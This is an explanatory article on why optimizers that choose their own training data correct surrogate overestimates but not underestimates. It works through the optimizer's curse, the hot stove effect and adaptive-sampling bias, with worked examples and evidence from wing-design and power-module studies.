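# Asymmetric error correction when an optimizer chooses its own training data

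## How an optimizer comes to choose its own training data

Surrogate-based optimization is a family of methods for finding good designs when testing a design is slow or expensive. Engineers and chemists use it on wings, molecules, alloys and circuit layouts. A computer model learns from the tests already done and predicts how untested designs would perform, and an optimization algorithm searches those predictions for a design to test next. The model then trains again with the new result included. Because the algorithm chooses which designs to test, the training set fills up with designs that earlier versions of the model predicted would perform well.

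Asymmetric error correction is the tendency of an optimizer that chooses its own training data to correct its model's overestimates but not its underestimates. This happens because the optimizer picks and tests designs that the model rates too high, but tends to skip those it rates too low.

### One round of a campaign

Wing design is a convenient example because the resources each step uses are known. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a test bed in which optimization programs and AI agents design wings for aircraft that fly just below the speed of sound. A *design* is one candidate that could be built and measured. Here it is a list of 38 numbers. Of these, 20 set the upper and lower profile of the wing's cross-section, and 18 set the wing's outline and how its shape changes along the span. The goal is to maximize the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, averaged over three flight speeds.

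A *measurement* is the compute-intensive evaluation whose result the loop treats as the truth. In WingBench it is a computational fluid dynamics (CFD) run, which numerically simulates the air flowing around the wing and takes about 30 processor-core hours. A *surrogate* is a model, trained on past measurements, that predicts the value of unmeasured designs. The WingBench surrogate, a neural network called AeroTransformer, takes about a second per wing. Each search may use up to 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 measurements. Measuring every combination of one high and one low setting for each of the 38 variables would take 2³⁸ runs, about 275 billion, so nearly all of a search's information about the space comes from predictions.

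A *campaign* is a series of rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. Fit the surrogate to all the measurements so far. For the first round these come from a starting sample.
2. Search the surrogate. An optimization algorithm runs it on many candidates, and an *acquisition rule*, the formula that decides which design to measure next, turns each prediction into a score.
3. Measure the design with the highest score, or the top few.
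4. Add the results to the data and retrain.

One of the WingBench baselines, an existing program called SMAC3, works this way. It measures 8 wings spread over the design space, then chooses the other 24 one at a time, basing each choice on the earlier results.

The simplest acquisition rule uses the predicted value as the score. Rehbach, Zaefferer and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Improvement versus Predicted Value in Surrogate-Based Optimization*, call a search under this rule "purely exploitative"; it is also commonly called *greedy selection*. Other rules also use the surrogate's uncertainty, for instance by adding an *exploration bonus* that grows with that uncertainty.

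A surrogate's error on a design is its prediction minus the true value. If the surrogate predicts an L/D of 33 for a wing and CFD returns 30, the error is +3 and the wing is a *false high*. If it predicts 27 for a wing that would reach 32, the error is −5 and the wing is a *false low*.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) defines *regret* as the true value of the best design in the pool minus the true value of the design the surrogate chose. If the best available wing would reach 33 and the search settles on one that reaches 31, the regret is 2, whatever the surrogate predicted for either. Regret can also be summed over a whole campaign. It cannot be computed while the campaign is running, because that would require the true value of the best design, and the purpose of the campaign is to find that design.

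### Predictions that come with an uncertainty

SMAC3's surrogate in WingBench is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a *predicted mean* and a *predicted standard deviation* for every design. The mean estimates the design's value, and the standard deviation estimates the typical size of the error in that estimate.

Both numbers follow from an assumption about similarity. The user supplies a formula, the kernel, that gives the correlation between the values of any two designs. It is close to 1 for two nearly identical wings and falls towards 0 as the wings differ more. Before any measurement, every design has the same mean *m* and the same standard deviation *s*. Now suppose that one exact measurement returns the value *y*. For another design whose correlation with the measured one is *r*, the predictions become

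mean = *m* + *r* (*y* − *m*)

standard deviation = *s* √(1 − *r*²)

Take a prior mean of 20, a prior standard deviation of 4 and a measured L/D of 28:

| Correlation with the measured wing | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (the wing itself) | 28.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 27.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 24.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 20.0 | 4.0 |

With many measurements, the behaviour is the same but the arithmetic uses matrices. If **K** holds the covariances between the measured designs, **k** the covariances between the new design and each measured one, and **y** the measured values, the mean is *m* + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**y** − *m*) and the variance is *s*² − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**. The mean is a weighted combination of the measured values, with more weight on designs similar to the new one.

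Far from all the data, the predicted mean returns to the overall average. A wing in an *unvisited region*, a part of the design space where nobody has measured a design, therefore gets a middling prediction however good it is. The standard deviation is large there because almost no data supports the prediction, but greedy selection uses only the mean.

Once the kernel is fixed, the standard deviation depends on where the measurements lie and not on the measured values **y**, which do not appear in the formula for the variance. Because the standard deviation follows from the similarity assumption, a surrogate with a poor kernel can have a small standard deviation where its prediction is badly wrong.

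### Why the top pick tends to be overrated

Suppose a search compares ten wings that all have a true L/D of exactly 30. The surrogate's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its prediction for any one wing is right on average. The search picks the wing with the highest prediction. The largest of ten independent standard normal draws averages about 1.54, so the winning prediction averages about 31.54, but the wing's measured L/D is 30. The winning prediction is too low only if all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

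Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. If the options are equally good and the errors are normal, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four. It grows more and more slowly as options are added, reaching about 3.2 for 1,000 designs.

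The direction of the effect does not depend on normal errors or equal designs. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let A be the design with the highest prediction and B the design that is truly best.

- The prediction for A is at least as high as the prediction for B, because the search picked A.
- The true value of A is at most the true value of B, because B is the best.
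- So the error on A (prediction minus truth) is at least as large as the error on B.
- Which design is B does not depend on the predictions. If the predictions are unbiased, the error on B averages zero, and the error on A therefore averages zero or more.

The effect shrinks as the designs' true values spread apart. Ten equally good wings are the worst case, because the errors alone decide the winner. For three designs whose true values lie one error standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the search picks the best design 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07. These figures are from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one standard deviation because of a simulation error, so the curse fades considerably more slowly than first reported.

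Selection also inflates the winner's score less when designs share errors. If the surrogate overrates every wing by the same amount, that error doesn't affect which wing wins. Similar designs usually have similar errors, so searching ten near-copies of one wing should inflate the winner's score less than searching ten unrelated wings.

In the ten-wing example the regret is zero because every choice was equally good. The curse concerns how far the winning prediction overshoots, so a search can suffer from it even when it picks the best option. A search can also lose value without any overshoot. If the surrogate underrates the best wing by 5 and predicts the runner-up exactly, a search that picks the runner-up gets the performance it predicted but misses the better wing.

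Ma and Zhao extend the calculation to large searches, using the term "selection tax". If a surrogate's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected overrating of the winner among *N* candidates is at most 2σ√(ln *N*). They also construct cases in which the overrating grows in proportion to √(ln *N*). For the 4,096 predictions of a WingBench search, the upper limit is about 5.8σ. This limit grows slowly with *N*, but a surrogate that takes little compute makes very large searches practical.

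Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can choose the worst candidate even when its R² (the share of the variation in true values that its predictions account for) is arbitrarily close to 1. For example, suppose 10,000 designs have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a surrogate predicts all of them exactly except the worst, which it places just above the best. Its R² is about 0.999, but its top pick has a true value of 0. Ma and Zhao also show that a surrogate with a very low R² can pick the best design, since selection depends only on which design has the highest prediction.

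Real searches can do worse than the ten-wing calculation suggests, because a surrogate's errors are larger in some parts of the design space than in others. In *ShapeBench*, a set of aerodynamic design tasks, Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) found that optimizers pushed parameters to the extremes of the design space, where even well-trained, carefully validated surrogates were least reliable.

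Smith and Winkler propose trusting noisier estimates less. The analyst states a prior belief about the values, combines it with each estimate by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. If the prior and the noise model are right, the winner is on average as good as its adjusted estimate. Ben-Haim objects that in practice it is unclear where these probability distributions come from. The same objection applies to Gaussian processes. Their predicted mean is an average of this kind, so a Gaussian process with the right prior mean, kernel and noise level would escape the optimizer's curse. But in a campaign, somebody has to choose those settings from a handful of measurements or from judgement, and the protection depends on how well they choose.

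### A fixed surrogate and a retrained one

If nobody updates the surrogate, its errors remain. *HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result for inductors and transformers on high-frequency chips. The optimizer returns a layout that the surrogate predicts will meet the target almost exactly, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows a large miss, even though the surrogate did well on held-out test data. The paper calls this the "optimization illusion" and says it occurs outside the range of the training data, especially near the limits of achievable performance. Searching the same surrogate harder does not help, because the same wrong layout still scores best.

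WingBench has a comparison that shows what feedback can change. Three of its baselines use the same search algorithm, CMA-ES, which samples groups of designs and shifts its sampling towards the ones that score well. One version completes its search of the surrogate first and then measures the 32 designs with the highest scores, in order. Another begins with the same kind of finished list but uses each result to decide which design on the list to measure next. The feedback-guided version alternates surrogate search with measurement, so that results also influence which new designs it generates. Many measurements return no score at all, because the software cannot build a usable grid around the wing or the flow calculation does not settle. AeroTransformer learned only from simulations that had succeeded, and it often predicts strong scores for wings on which CFD tends to fail. Yang and colleagues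 report these shares of measurements that returned a valid score:

| Method | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list, no feedback | 0% | 26% | 37% |
| Fixed list, reordered after each result | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Feedback changes the new designs | 4% | 77% | 77% |

Reordering a finished list achieved almost nothing, since every design on it came from the same uncorrected search. Guiding the search with feedback made the recommendations more reliable but did not improve the quality of the successful ones. At medium lift, successful recommendations from the fixed lists averaged an L/D of about 33.2, slightly above the 33.0 of the feedback-guided version. The comparison is limited as evidence about retraining because the feedback went into additional models that guide the search alongside AeroTransformer, and the three versions also spread their surrogate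 predictions differently over the search. At low lift, all three failed on nearly every measurement.

Full retraining also changes the predictions themselves. If a Gaussian process predicts 33 for a wing and the measurement returns 30, the refitted model predicts 30 or close to it for that wing. Its predictions for similar wings fall as well, by amounts that depend on their correlation with the measured wing. Another wing now has the highest prediction. If that prediction is too high, the next measurement reveals the error, and the process repeats with the new highest prediction.

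The surrogate's current predictions, however, determine where each of these measurements is made. The same design space may contain a wing with a prediction of 27 that would actually reach 34, or a whole unvisited region that the surrogate predicts to be average. Neither will reach the top of the ranking unless measurements made elsewhere happen to raise its prediction, so retraining on the surrogate's own picks can leave such errors uncorrected.

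## Why measuring the best-looking designs corrects overestimates but not underestimates

The argument for this asymmetry rests on two premises about a greedy campaign.

- Only measured designs correct the surrogate. A wrong prediction stays wrong until somebody measures the design and adds the result to the training data.
- Greedy selection measures only the design with the highest prediction.

When a campaign measures the designs its model ranks highest, the direction of a prediction error affects how soon it is corrected. Overrating a design moves it up the ranking, so the campaign measures it sooner, while underrating a design moves it down and delays its measurement. Larger errors strengthen both effects.

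Both premises are simplifications. Measurements can contain errors, a surrogate uses results from one design to predict others, and some surrogates cannot fit all their training data. The example below leaves out these complications.

### Six designs with exact measurements

Suppose a campaign has six candidate designs. Each measurement returns the true value, and measuring one design does not change the predictions for the others.

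| Design | Predicted value | True value | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| D | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| E | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Greedy selection measures A, which has the highest prediction, and gets 5. The retrained surrogate predicts 5 for A, so D leads with 7. Measuring D gives 4, so B leads with 6, and measuring B gives 6. No other design has a prediction above 6, so greedy selection keeps measuring B and getting 6.

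The best design is C, with a value of 9, but the campaign never measures it, so the regret is 3. E would also have beaten B.

The surrogate's average absolute error, a common measure of accuracy, has fallen from 2.3 to 1.3, but its bias has grown. At the start, it rated the six designs only 0.3 too low on average because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled. It now rates them 1.3 too low on average because the campaign has corrected both overestimates but neither underestimate.

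Some programs never measure the same design twice. With that rule, the campaign would go on to measure E and then C, and would find the best design on its fifth measurement. This works because there are only six designs. In a space like WingBench's, with 38 variables, a program that cannot remeasure the wing it predicts to be best can measure a slightly altered copy instead, and there are far more such copies than the budget allows it to measure.

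### Which errors survive

Let *v* be the value of the best measured design. With exact measurements, greedy selection settles once no unmeasured design has a prediction above *v*. Any better design that remains unmeasured then has a true value above *v* but a prediction no higher than *v*, so it is a false low, a design the surrogate underrates.

An underestimate does not always do this damage. If the surrogate had predicted 6.5 for E, the campaign would have measured E right after D, found 7, and settled on it. The prediction would still have been too low, but high enough to beat B. An underestimated design goes unmeasured when its prediction falls below the value of a design the campaign has already measured.

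Some overestimates also go uncorrected. If a seventh design, G, had a prediction of 5.5 and a true value of 2, it would rank below B, which has a value of 6. G would not be measured, and its error of +3.5 would remain. This does no harm as long as the campaign has B, because nobody would choose G over it.

The false highs that matter have predictions above *v*, and they are found one at a time. Correcting the highest prediction doesn't ensure that the next highest is accurate. D's error was undetected while A ranked first, so an engineer who measured A, rejected it and then built D based on its prediction would have ended up with a design whose true value was 4.

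Correcting overestimates can use up a whole measurement budget. If 1,000 designs all have a true value of 30, and their predictions have independent errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 500 designs will be overestimated. Suppose also that measuring one design doesn't change the predictions for the others. Greedy selection then measures the designs in descending order of predicted value, gets 30 each time, and needs about 500 measurements to correct all the overestimates. WingBench's budget of 32 measurements would leave about 470 uncorrected.

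A stronger search can also find new overestimates even if the surrogate doesn't change. A search of a million candidates may find a narrow false peak that a search of 100 misses. Ma and Zhao's upper limit on how much the winner is overrated on average, 2σ√(ln *N*), rises from 4.3σ to 7.4σ as *N* goes from 100 to a million. A surrogate that seemed reliable with a weak optimizer can therefore become misleading with a stronger one.

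More rounds and stronger searches thus expose the remaining false highs. They do much less to expose a false low like C, because a stronger search is only better at finding high predictions, and C's prediction is low. An exploration bonus can help by letting a design with a low prediction rank at the top if the prediction is uncertain enough.

### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study organizations described this asymmetry long before the current generation of surrogates. Denrell and March (2001) named it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They showed that learning itself can explain why people and organizations often seem to avoid risk and resist change, which is usually attributed to a trait such as a dislike of uncertainty. A learner who repeats whatever has worked will drop an option that at first looks worse than it is, and will then get no more evidence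 about it.

This asymmetry especially disadvantages risky and new options. A risky option has variable results, so its first result is more likely to be bad. A new option may look poor until the learner has some practice with it.

*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter on the subject, uses restaurants as its example. People go back to the ones they liked and avoid the ones where they ate badly. Later visits will show them if a good meal was a fluke, but they won't find out if a bad meal was a fluke because they don't return.

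Denrell and March also found that anything that weakens the tendency to repeat success reduces the bias, including slower learning, imprecise learning and poor recall of past results. These changes also make the learner more likely to stay with options that really are bad.

In the six-design example, a measurement error could help. If the measurement of B had mistakenly returned 4.5, A and E would have tied for the highest prediction at 5, and a campaign that broke the tie in favour of E would have discovered its value of 7. The same kind of error could also have kept a good design from being chosen, so it is not a dependable way to find C.

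The diner has a low opinion of the restaurant because of a bad meal there. In a design campaign, however, a surrogate can underrate a design that nobody has measured, purely because of how it extrapolates from other designs. In both cases, the low rating prevents the measurement that would correct it.

### What measurement error adds

When measurements are noisy, one result doesn't settle a design's value, so measuring a design may not correct its prediction. Noise also adds to the underestimates that can go uncorrected, because an unlucky result can make the model underestimate a design it had rated accurately.

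Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose results average zero. A learner tries it twice. If the average is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and if it is negative, only once more.

- Suppose the first two results average +1. Their sum is 2, and the ten further results add zero on average. The expected average over all twelve is 2/12, or about 0.17.
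- Suppose the first two results average −1. Their sum is −2, and the single further result adds zero on average. The expected average over all three is −2/3, or about −0.67.

The two first impressions were wrong by the same amount, but after the second stage the bad one is four times as far from the truth as the good one. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) describes the same split between lucky histories, which return to the true mean, and unlucky ones, which get stuck below it. This biases the averages downward. Denrell notes that the bias can be significant in the short run but disappears as the number of samples grows.

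Greedy selection measures only the favourite, but in Denrell's case the learner still tries the unlucky option, only less often. Denrell compares this to a firm that prefers graduates of one university and hires a few from another when it runs short. A campaign that spends most of its budget on designs with high predictions and a little on others will have a weaker form of the same problem.

Many engineering campaigns don't have this kind of noise. A simulation with fixed settings normally returns the same answer each time. Its errors come from how it approximates the physics, so repeating the run does not average them out.

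### When one result changes other predictions

Real surrogates generalize, so measuring one design can change the predictions for others. Measurements of nearby designs might therefore correct an underestimate. This is the most serious objection to the premise that only measuring a design corrects its prediction.

In a Gaussian process, a surprise in one measurement shifts the prediction for an equally uncertain design by the surprise times the correlation between the two designs. If A and C in the six-design example have a correlation of 0.5, and measuring A returns 5 against a prediction of 8, the surprise of −3 lowers the prediction for C by 1.5, from 3 to 1.5. C's true value is 9, so generalizing from A has made the underestimate of C worse.

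Because of the optimizer's curse, the designs that greedy selection picks tend to return less than predicted. With positive correlations, these low results also lower the predictions for similar designs. This helps when those designs are also overestimated, since one measurement then corrects many predictions. It does harm when a good design resembles an overestimated one.

Measuring one design can also raise the prediction for an underestimated one, but greedy selection will choose the underestimated design only if its prediction rises above the best measured value. Suppose E measures 7 against a prediction of 5, and C and E have a correlation of 0.8. C's prediction rises by 1.6 to 4.6, which is closer to the truth, but greedy selection stays with E at 7. Predictions are most likely to rise far enough when a series of measured designs leads towards the good region, with each result better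 than predicted and each raising the predictions for designs a little further along.

Generalization was part of the hot stove story from the start. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that after jumping on a hot stove, a cat will never jump on a hot one again, but it won't jump on a cold one either. The cat wrongly applies a true lesson about hot stoves to all stoves, and it can't discover the mistake while it avoids them.

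*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports a similar bias in people who sort things into categories while attending to only some of their features. Simulations produced the bias, and an experiment found evidence of it in people's decisions. If a surrogate gives too little weight to the variable that separates good designs from bad ones, one bad result can likewise lower its predictions for a whole group of designs.

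### Surrogates that cannot fit their own data

A Gaussian process with exact measurements reproduces every result it trains on, but other surrogates may not. For example, if three evenly spaced designs have measured values of 5, 9 and 5, the least-squares straight line through them is flat at about 6.3. It underestimates the middle design by 2.7 and overestimates the other two by 1.3, even though all three are in the training data.

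A surrogate with limited capacity may therefore still overestimate or underestimate a design after it has been measured. The optimizer may then return to an overestimated design and get the same disappointing result. If the surrogate underestimates the best design measured so far, an engineer can still choose that design from the recorded results, but the surrogate will not direct the search to the area around it, where there may be better designs.

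### Evidence from power modules

*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) shows the optimism of selected designs, its partial correction and the leftover error in a study of power modules, which switch the current in electric vehicles and renewable-energy converters. A design specifies the thicknesses of two copper layers and the ceramic layer between them, and which of four ceramics to use. The aim is to reduce the warping of the module, the stress in the ceramic and the strain in the solder at the same time. Each measurement is a simulation of the manufacturing process and takes about 2.9 hours.

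Yeh first simulated 60 designs, spread evenly over the thicknesses and materials, and used 48 to train the surrogates and 12 to test them. The surrogates were support vector regressions, which ignore errors within a set tolerance and balance larger errors against the smoothness of the fit. Several optimizers then searched the surrogates' predictions, and Yeh simulated the designs they selected.

Lower stress is better here, so a design whose predicted stress is too low is a false high, meaning it looks better than it is.

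The warping surrogate was accurate, with a test R² of 0.99 and an average error of 0.5% on the selected designs. The stress surrogate was poor, with a test R² of about 0.31, and its errors depended strongly on the optimizer's objective. For the designs that two of the optimizers, a swarm method and a genetic algorithm, chose for low warping, it underestimated stress by only 1.3% and 0.3%, respectively. The underestimate was 16.5% and 13.4% for the designs they chose as the best balance of the three aims, and about 26% for those they chose for low stress. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because these designs also lie in different parts of the design space. Yeh found that the optimizers concentrated on the limits of the allowed thicknesses, where training data was sparsest.

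Yeh then added the simulated designs to the training set, retrained and searched again, then repeated the process once. The table gives the error in predicted stress for the designs that the swarm method and the genetic algorithm selected each time.

| Training designs | Best balance of aims | Lowest predicted stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | −16.5%, −13.4% | −26.3%, −26.0% |
| 61 | −1.2%, +2.5% | −10.3%, −10.4% |
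| 69 | not selected | −9.8%, −9.6% |

One round of correction removed nearly all the error on the balanced designs and more than half of it on the low-stress designs. The next round barely changed the low-stress errors. In all three searches, the low-stress picks had nearly the same simulated stress, between 12.86 and 13.02 MPa. The optimizers seem to have kept returning to similar designs, where the surrogate still underestimated the stress by about 10%. Limited surrogate capacity would explain the remaining error.

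The remaining 10% could also come from the simulation itself. When Yeh reran four designs on a finer mesh, the changes in computed ceramic stress ranged from −15.9% to +15.1%. Yeh concludes that the 10% cannot be separated from this mesh error and treats all the ceramic-stress results as indicative only.

None of the designs that Yeh simulated after a search had a lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60, at 10.55 MPa. The retrained surrogates also seem to have underrated that design. After the retraining rounds, the lowest predicted stress that either optimizer found was about 11.6 MPa. The search covered the thicknesses and material of the 10.55 MPa design, so if the optimizers found the lowest prediction available, the predicted stress for this design must have been about 11.6 MPa or higher.

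The test set contains a much larger false low, an alumina design numbered D18 with thick copper on both faces and a thin ceramic layer. Its simulated stress is 10.78 MPa, among the lowest of the 60 and below that of every design the optimizers selected. The first surrogate's prediction was off by 11.8 MPa. Yeh does not state the direction of the error, but an error the other way would mean a predicted stress below zero, so the prediction was almost certainly about 22.6 MPa. That is worse than the 60-design average of 19.6 MPa.

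Only one training design came from that corner of the space. It used a different ceramic, silicon nitride, and had a stress of 27.65 MPa. The surrogate may well have generalized from that bad result to the whole corner, although Yeh did not test this explanation.

The falling errors in the table could not have revealed D18 because they cover only designs that the surrogate rated highly. A campaign can bring those errors close to zero regardless of the surrogate's errors on other designs. In the six-design example, the errors on successive picks are +3, +3 and 0, so the model appears to have become accurate, but it still underrates C by 6. The R² on Yeh's test set is better evidence because no optimizer chose those designs. It rose from 0.31 to 0.49 over the retraining rounds, so the surrogate did improve outside its own picks. But R² combines overestimates and underestimates in one number,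 and 12 designs are a small sample.

Yeh could identify the error on D18 only because the balanced plan had included it among the 60 designs before any search began. Greedy selection on stress would have reached D18 only after measuring every design with a predicted stress below about 22.6 MPa. Denrell's web page *Hot Stove Effect* describes a similar protection in social life, where friends and bosses push people into activities they would otherwise have avoided.

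## The bias that selective sampling leaves in the data

Each of Yeh's simulations gives one fixed number for one design. Laboratory results often vary between two batches of the same adhesive, so chemists repeat the test and take the average. That average is right in expectation if the number of repeats doesn't depend on the results. In a campaign the number usually does depend on them, because the chemists retest the mixtures that started well. The average strength they record for a mixture then tends to be too low, even though they have made no mistakes in testing or calculation.

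### Two tests, then ten more or one more

The two-stage learner from the previous section shows how large this bias can be. It tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average result is positive or once more if it is negative. The results are normally distributed with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

1. The average of the first two results has a standard deviation of about 0.71. Half of the time it is positive, with a mean of 0.56, and half of the time it is negative, with a mean of −0.56.
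2. After a positive start, the learner ends up with twelve results. The first two have 2/12 of the weight and the ten new ones average zero, so the expected final average is 0.56 × 2/12, or 0.094.
3. After a negative start, the learner ends up with three results. The first two have 2/3 of the weight, so the expected final average is −0.56 × 2/3, or −0.376.
4. Both starts are equally likely, so the overall expected average is halfway between 0.094 and −0.376, which is −0.141.

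Denrell also reports that 58.7% of the final averages are negative, though an exact calculation gives 58.5%. The ten extra tests turn 37% of the positive starts negative, while the single extra test turns only 20% of the negative starts positive.

For *k* first results, *h* more after a good start and *l* more after a bad one, with the true mean as the dividing line, the bias is

−*σ* √*k* (*h* − *l*) / (√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*))

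where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single result. Five times as much noise gives five times the bias, −0.705. If *h* is smaller than *l*, the bias is positive. A laboratory that accepts a good result after one more test but repeats a bad one ten times would overestimate by 0.141. Denrell proves that the direction holds for any distribution with a finite mean, as long as the number of further tests always rises, or always falls, with the first average. A learner who gives extra weight to recent results has the same bias.

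No individual result is biased in this example. If 1,000 learners follow the rule, about 500 get good starts, and their first two results add up to about +564. The other 500 get bad starts, which add up to about −564. The later results add zero on average, so the average of all 7,500 results is correct in expectation. The bias appears when each learner takes a separate average, because the learners with low averages have fewer results to dilute their bad starts.

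Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the bias of an option's average equals minus the covariance between the average and the number of results, divided by the expected number of results. The covariance here is 1.06 and the expected number is 7.5, which gives −0.141 again. The formula holds for any rule for choosing what to test next, provided that each result is an independent draw and the expected number of tests is finite.

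### Several options competing for tests

A campaign has a limited number of tests to divide among its options. Statisticians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average results are unknown. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, by Xinkun Nie and colleagues, proves a theorem about selection rules that meet two conditions.

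- **Exploit.** Compare two histories that differ only in the results of one option, with the same number of results for it in each. If the rule picks the option when its average is lower, it also picks it when its average is higher.
- **Independence of Irrelevant Options.** When the rule passes over an option, that option's results have no effect on which of the others it picks.

When both conditions hold, the expected average of any option's results, even the best option's, is at most its true mean at any round chosen in advance. The expected average equals the true mean only if the number of times the option is tested doesn't depend on its own results. Greedy selection meets both conditions, and so does lil' UCB, a rule with an exploration bonus. Exploit compares histories with equal numbers of results, so a rule can meet it and still favour options with little data.

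The second condition usually fails when a surrogate generalizes between designs. A good result for one mixture raises the predictions for similar mixtures, so it changes which of the others ranks highest. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover a campaign that uses a Gaussian process.

The smallest example has two options and three rounds, and each test either succeeds (1) or fails (0). The learner tries each option once, then tests the one with the higher result again, choosing option 1 if they tie. If both options succeed half of the time, the four possible starts are equally likely:

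| First results (option 1, option 2) | Third test | Expected average, option 1 | Expected average, option 2 | Expected value of the higher average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | Option 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Option 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | Option 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0 | Option 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All four starts | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

Both options have a true mean of 0.5, so both have a bias of −0.0625.

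For success probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the bias of option 1 is −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. Option 1 misses a second test only when it fails and option 2 succeeds, which happens with probability (1 − μ₁)μ₂. Its average then stays at 0, whereas a second test would have raised it to an expected μ₁/2. Multiplying this shortfall by its probability gives the size of the bias.

Option 2's average is biased low for the opposite reason. The option gets a second test only after a success, when another result can lower its average but not raise it. The bias is −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁).

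The better option can have the larger bias. With μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₂ = 0.8, the biases are −0.036 and −0.008.

Nie and colleagues also simulated five options with true means from 0.25 to 1 and a noise standard deviation of 1. After 100 rounds of greedy selection, at least three of the five averages were below their true means in 66% of 10,000 runs. With unbiased, independent averages, this would happen half the time.

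Greedy selection may never add results for an option it has dropped, so the bias can persist. In simulations with two options, the bias was −0.32 after 16 rounds and still −0.20 after 1,000.

### Why the reported winner still looks too good

On average, the top-ranked design looks better than it is because of the optimizer's curse, even though each option taken separately looks worse than it is, by Nie's theorem. Both hold in the three-round example, where each option's true mean is 0.5. Each option's sample average has an expected value of 0.4375, but the higher of the two averages, in the last column of the table, has an expected value of 0.6875. An experimenter who reports the apparent winner therefore overestimates it by 0.1875 on average. The lower average has an expected value of 0.1875, which is 0.3125 too low.

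The theorem applies to one fixed option across all possible histories, including those in which it does badly. The curse applies to whichever option is ahead at the end, which can differ between histories.

Shin and colleagues trace these biases to three decisions, each of which can depend on the results. They use the term "optimistic" for a decision that responds to a higher result in one of these ways:

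- Optimistic sampling means that a higher result for an option leads to more tests of it. This makes averages too low.
- Optimistic stopping means that a higher result ends the experiment sooner. This makes averages too high.
- Optimistic choosing means that a higher result makes the experimenter more likely to report that option. This also makes averages too high.

Each of these directions holds when the other two decisions don't depend on the results.

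Stopping can bias an average even with a single option. Suppose an experimenter tests an option that succeeds half the time and stops at the first success. The average is 1 if the success comes on the first test, 1/2 if it comes on the second, and 1/3 if it comes on the third. The expected average is about 0.69, although the true success rate is 0.5. Long runs of failures would balance the early successes if every test counted equally, but each run counts as one average regardless of its length.

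When an experiment involves all three decisions, the total bias can go either way. Shin and colleagues study one version of lil' UCB, which stops once one option has been tested sufficiently more times than all the others combined and then reports that option. They prove that the reported average is too high in expectation. In simulations with three options whose means were 1, 3 or 5 apart, the overestimate was larger for wider gaps, because the rule stopped sooner and had fewer results to average. When they wrote, it was not known whether other procedures for finding the best option have the same bias.

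They call the earlier paper's message "misleading for practitioners" because it covers only a fixed option at a fixed time. Nie and colleagues state that limit and explain in their discussion why the winner is overestimated, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis. The limit matters for the chemists, though. If they stop when a mixture reaches the target strength and report that mixture, its recorded strength is probably too high, while the strengths of the mixtures they dropped early are probably too low. A surrogate trained on these averages inherits both errors.

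### Correcting the averages

One way to avoid this bias is data splitting, which takes two results each time the rule picks an option. The rule uses only the first result to make later choices, and the experimenter estimates the mean from the second. The estimate is unbiased because the second results never influence a choice, but it leaves out half of the data. In Nie's simulations with 8 to 40 rounds, its mean squared error, which counts both bias and random scatter, was 1% to 35% higher than that of ordinary averages.

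Nie and colleagues propose the conditional maximum likelihood estimator, which estimates the true means as the values that best explain the results, given the sequence of options that the rule picked. The calculation requires the probability of each pick. Under greedy selection that probability is always 0 or 1, which makes the calculation badly behaved, so they add random noise to each option's score before every pick. With their choice of noise, the probability of picking an option is proportional to exp(score/*τ*), where *τ* sets the size of the noise.

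In the same short simulations, this method left 1.6% to 18% of the original bias and 40% to 99% of the original mean squared error. After 1,000 rounds of greedy selection, it left at most 1% of the bias and about 1% of the mean squared error.

Much of the improvement at 1,000 rounds probably comes from the noise rather than the estimator. For two options with true means of 1.0 and 0.75 and *τ* = 1, the noisy rule would pick the worse option about 44% of the time. It would collect hundreds of results for an option that plain greedy selection might have dropped after one or two. With that much data, ordinary averages would also be accurate. Those tests would add to the cost of a campaign to find the best design.

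Neither method can repair data that somebody has already collected by an ordinary greedy rule, because both change how the experimenter collects it.

### Beliefs that allow for the amount of data

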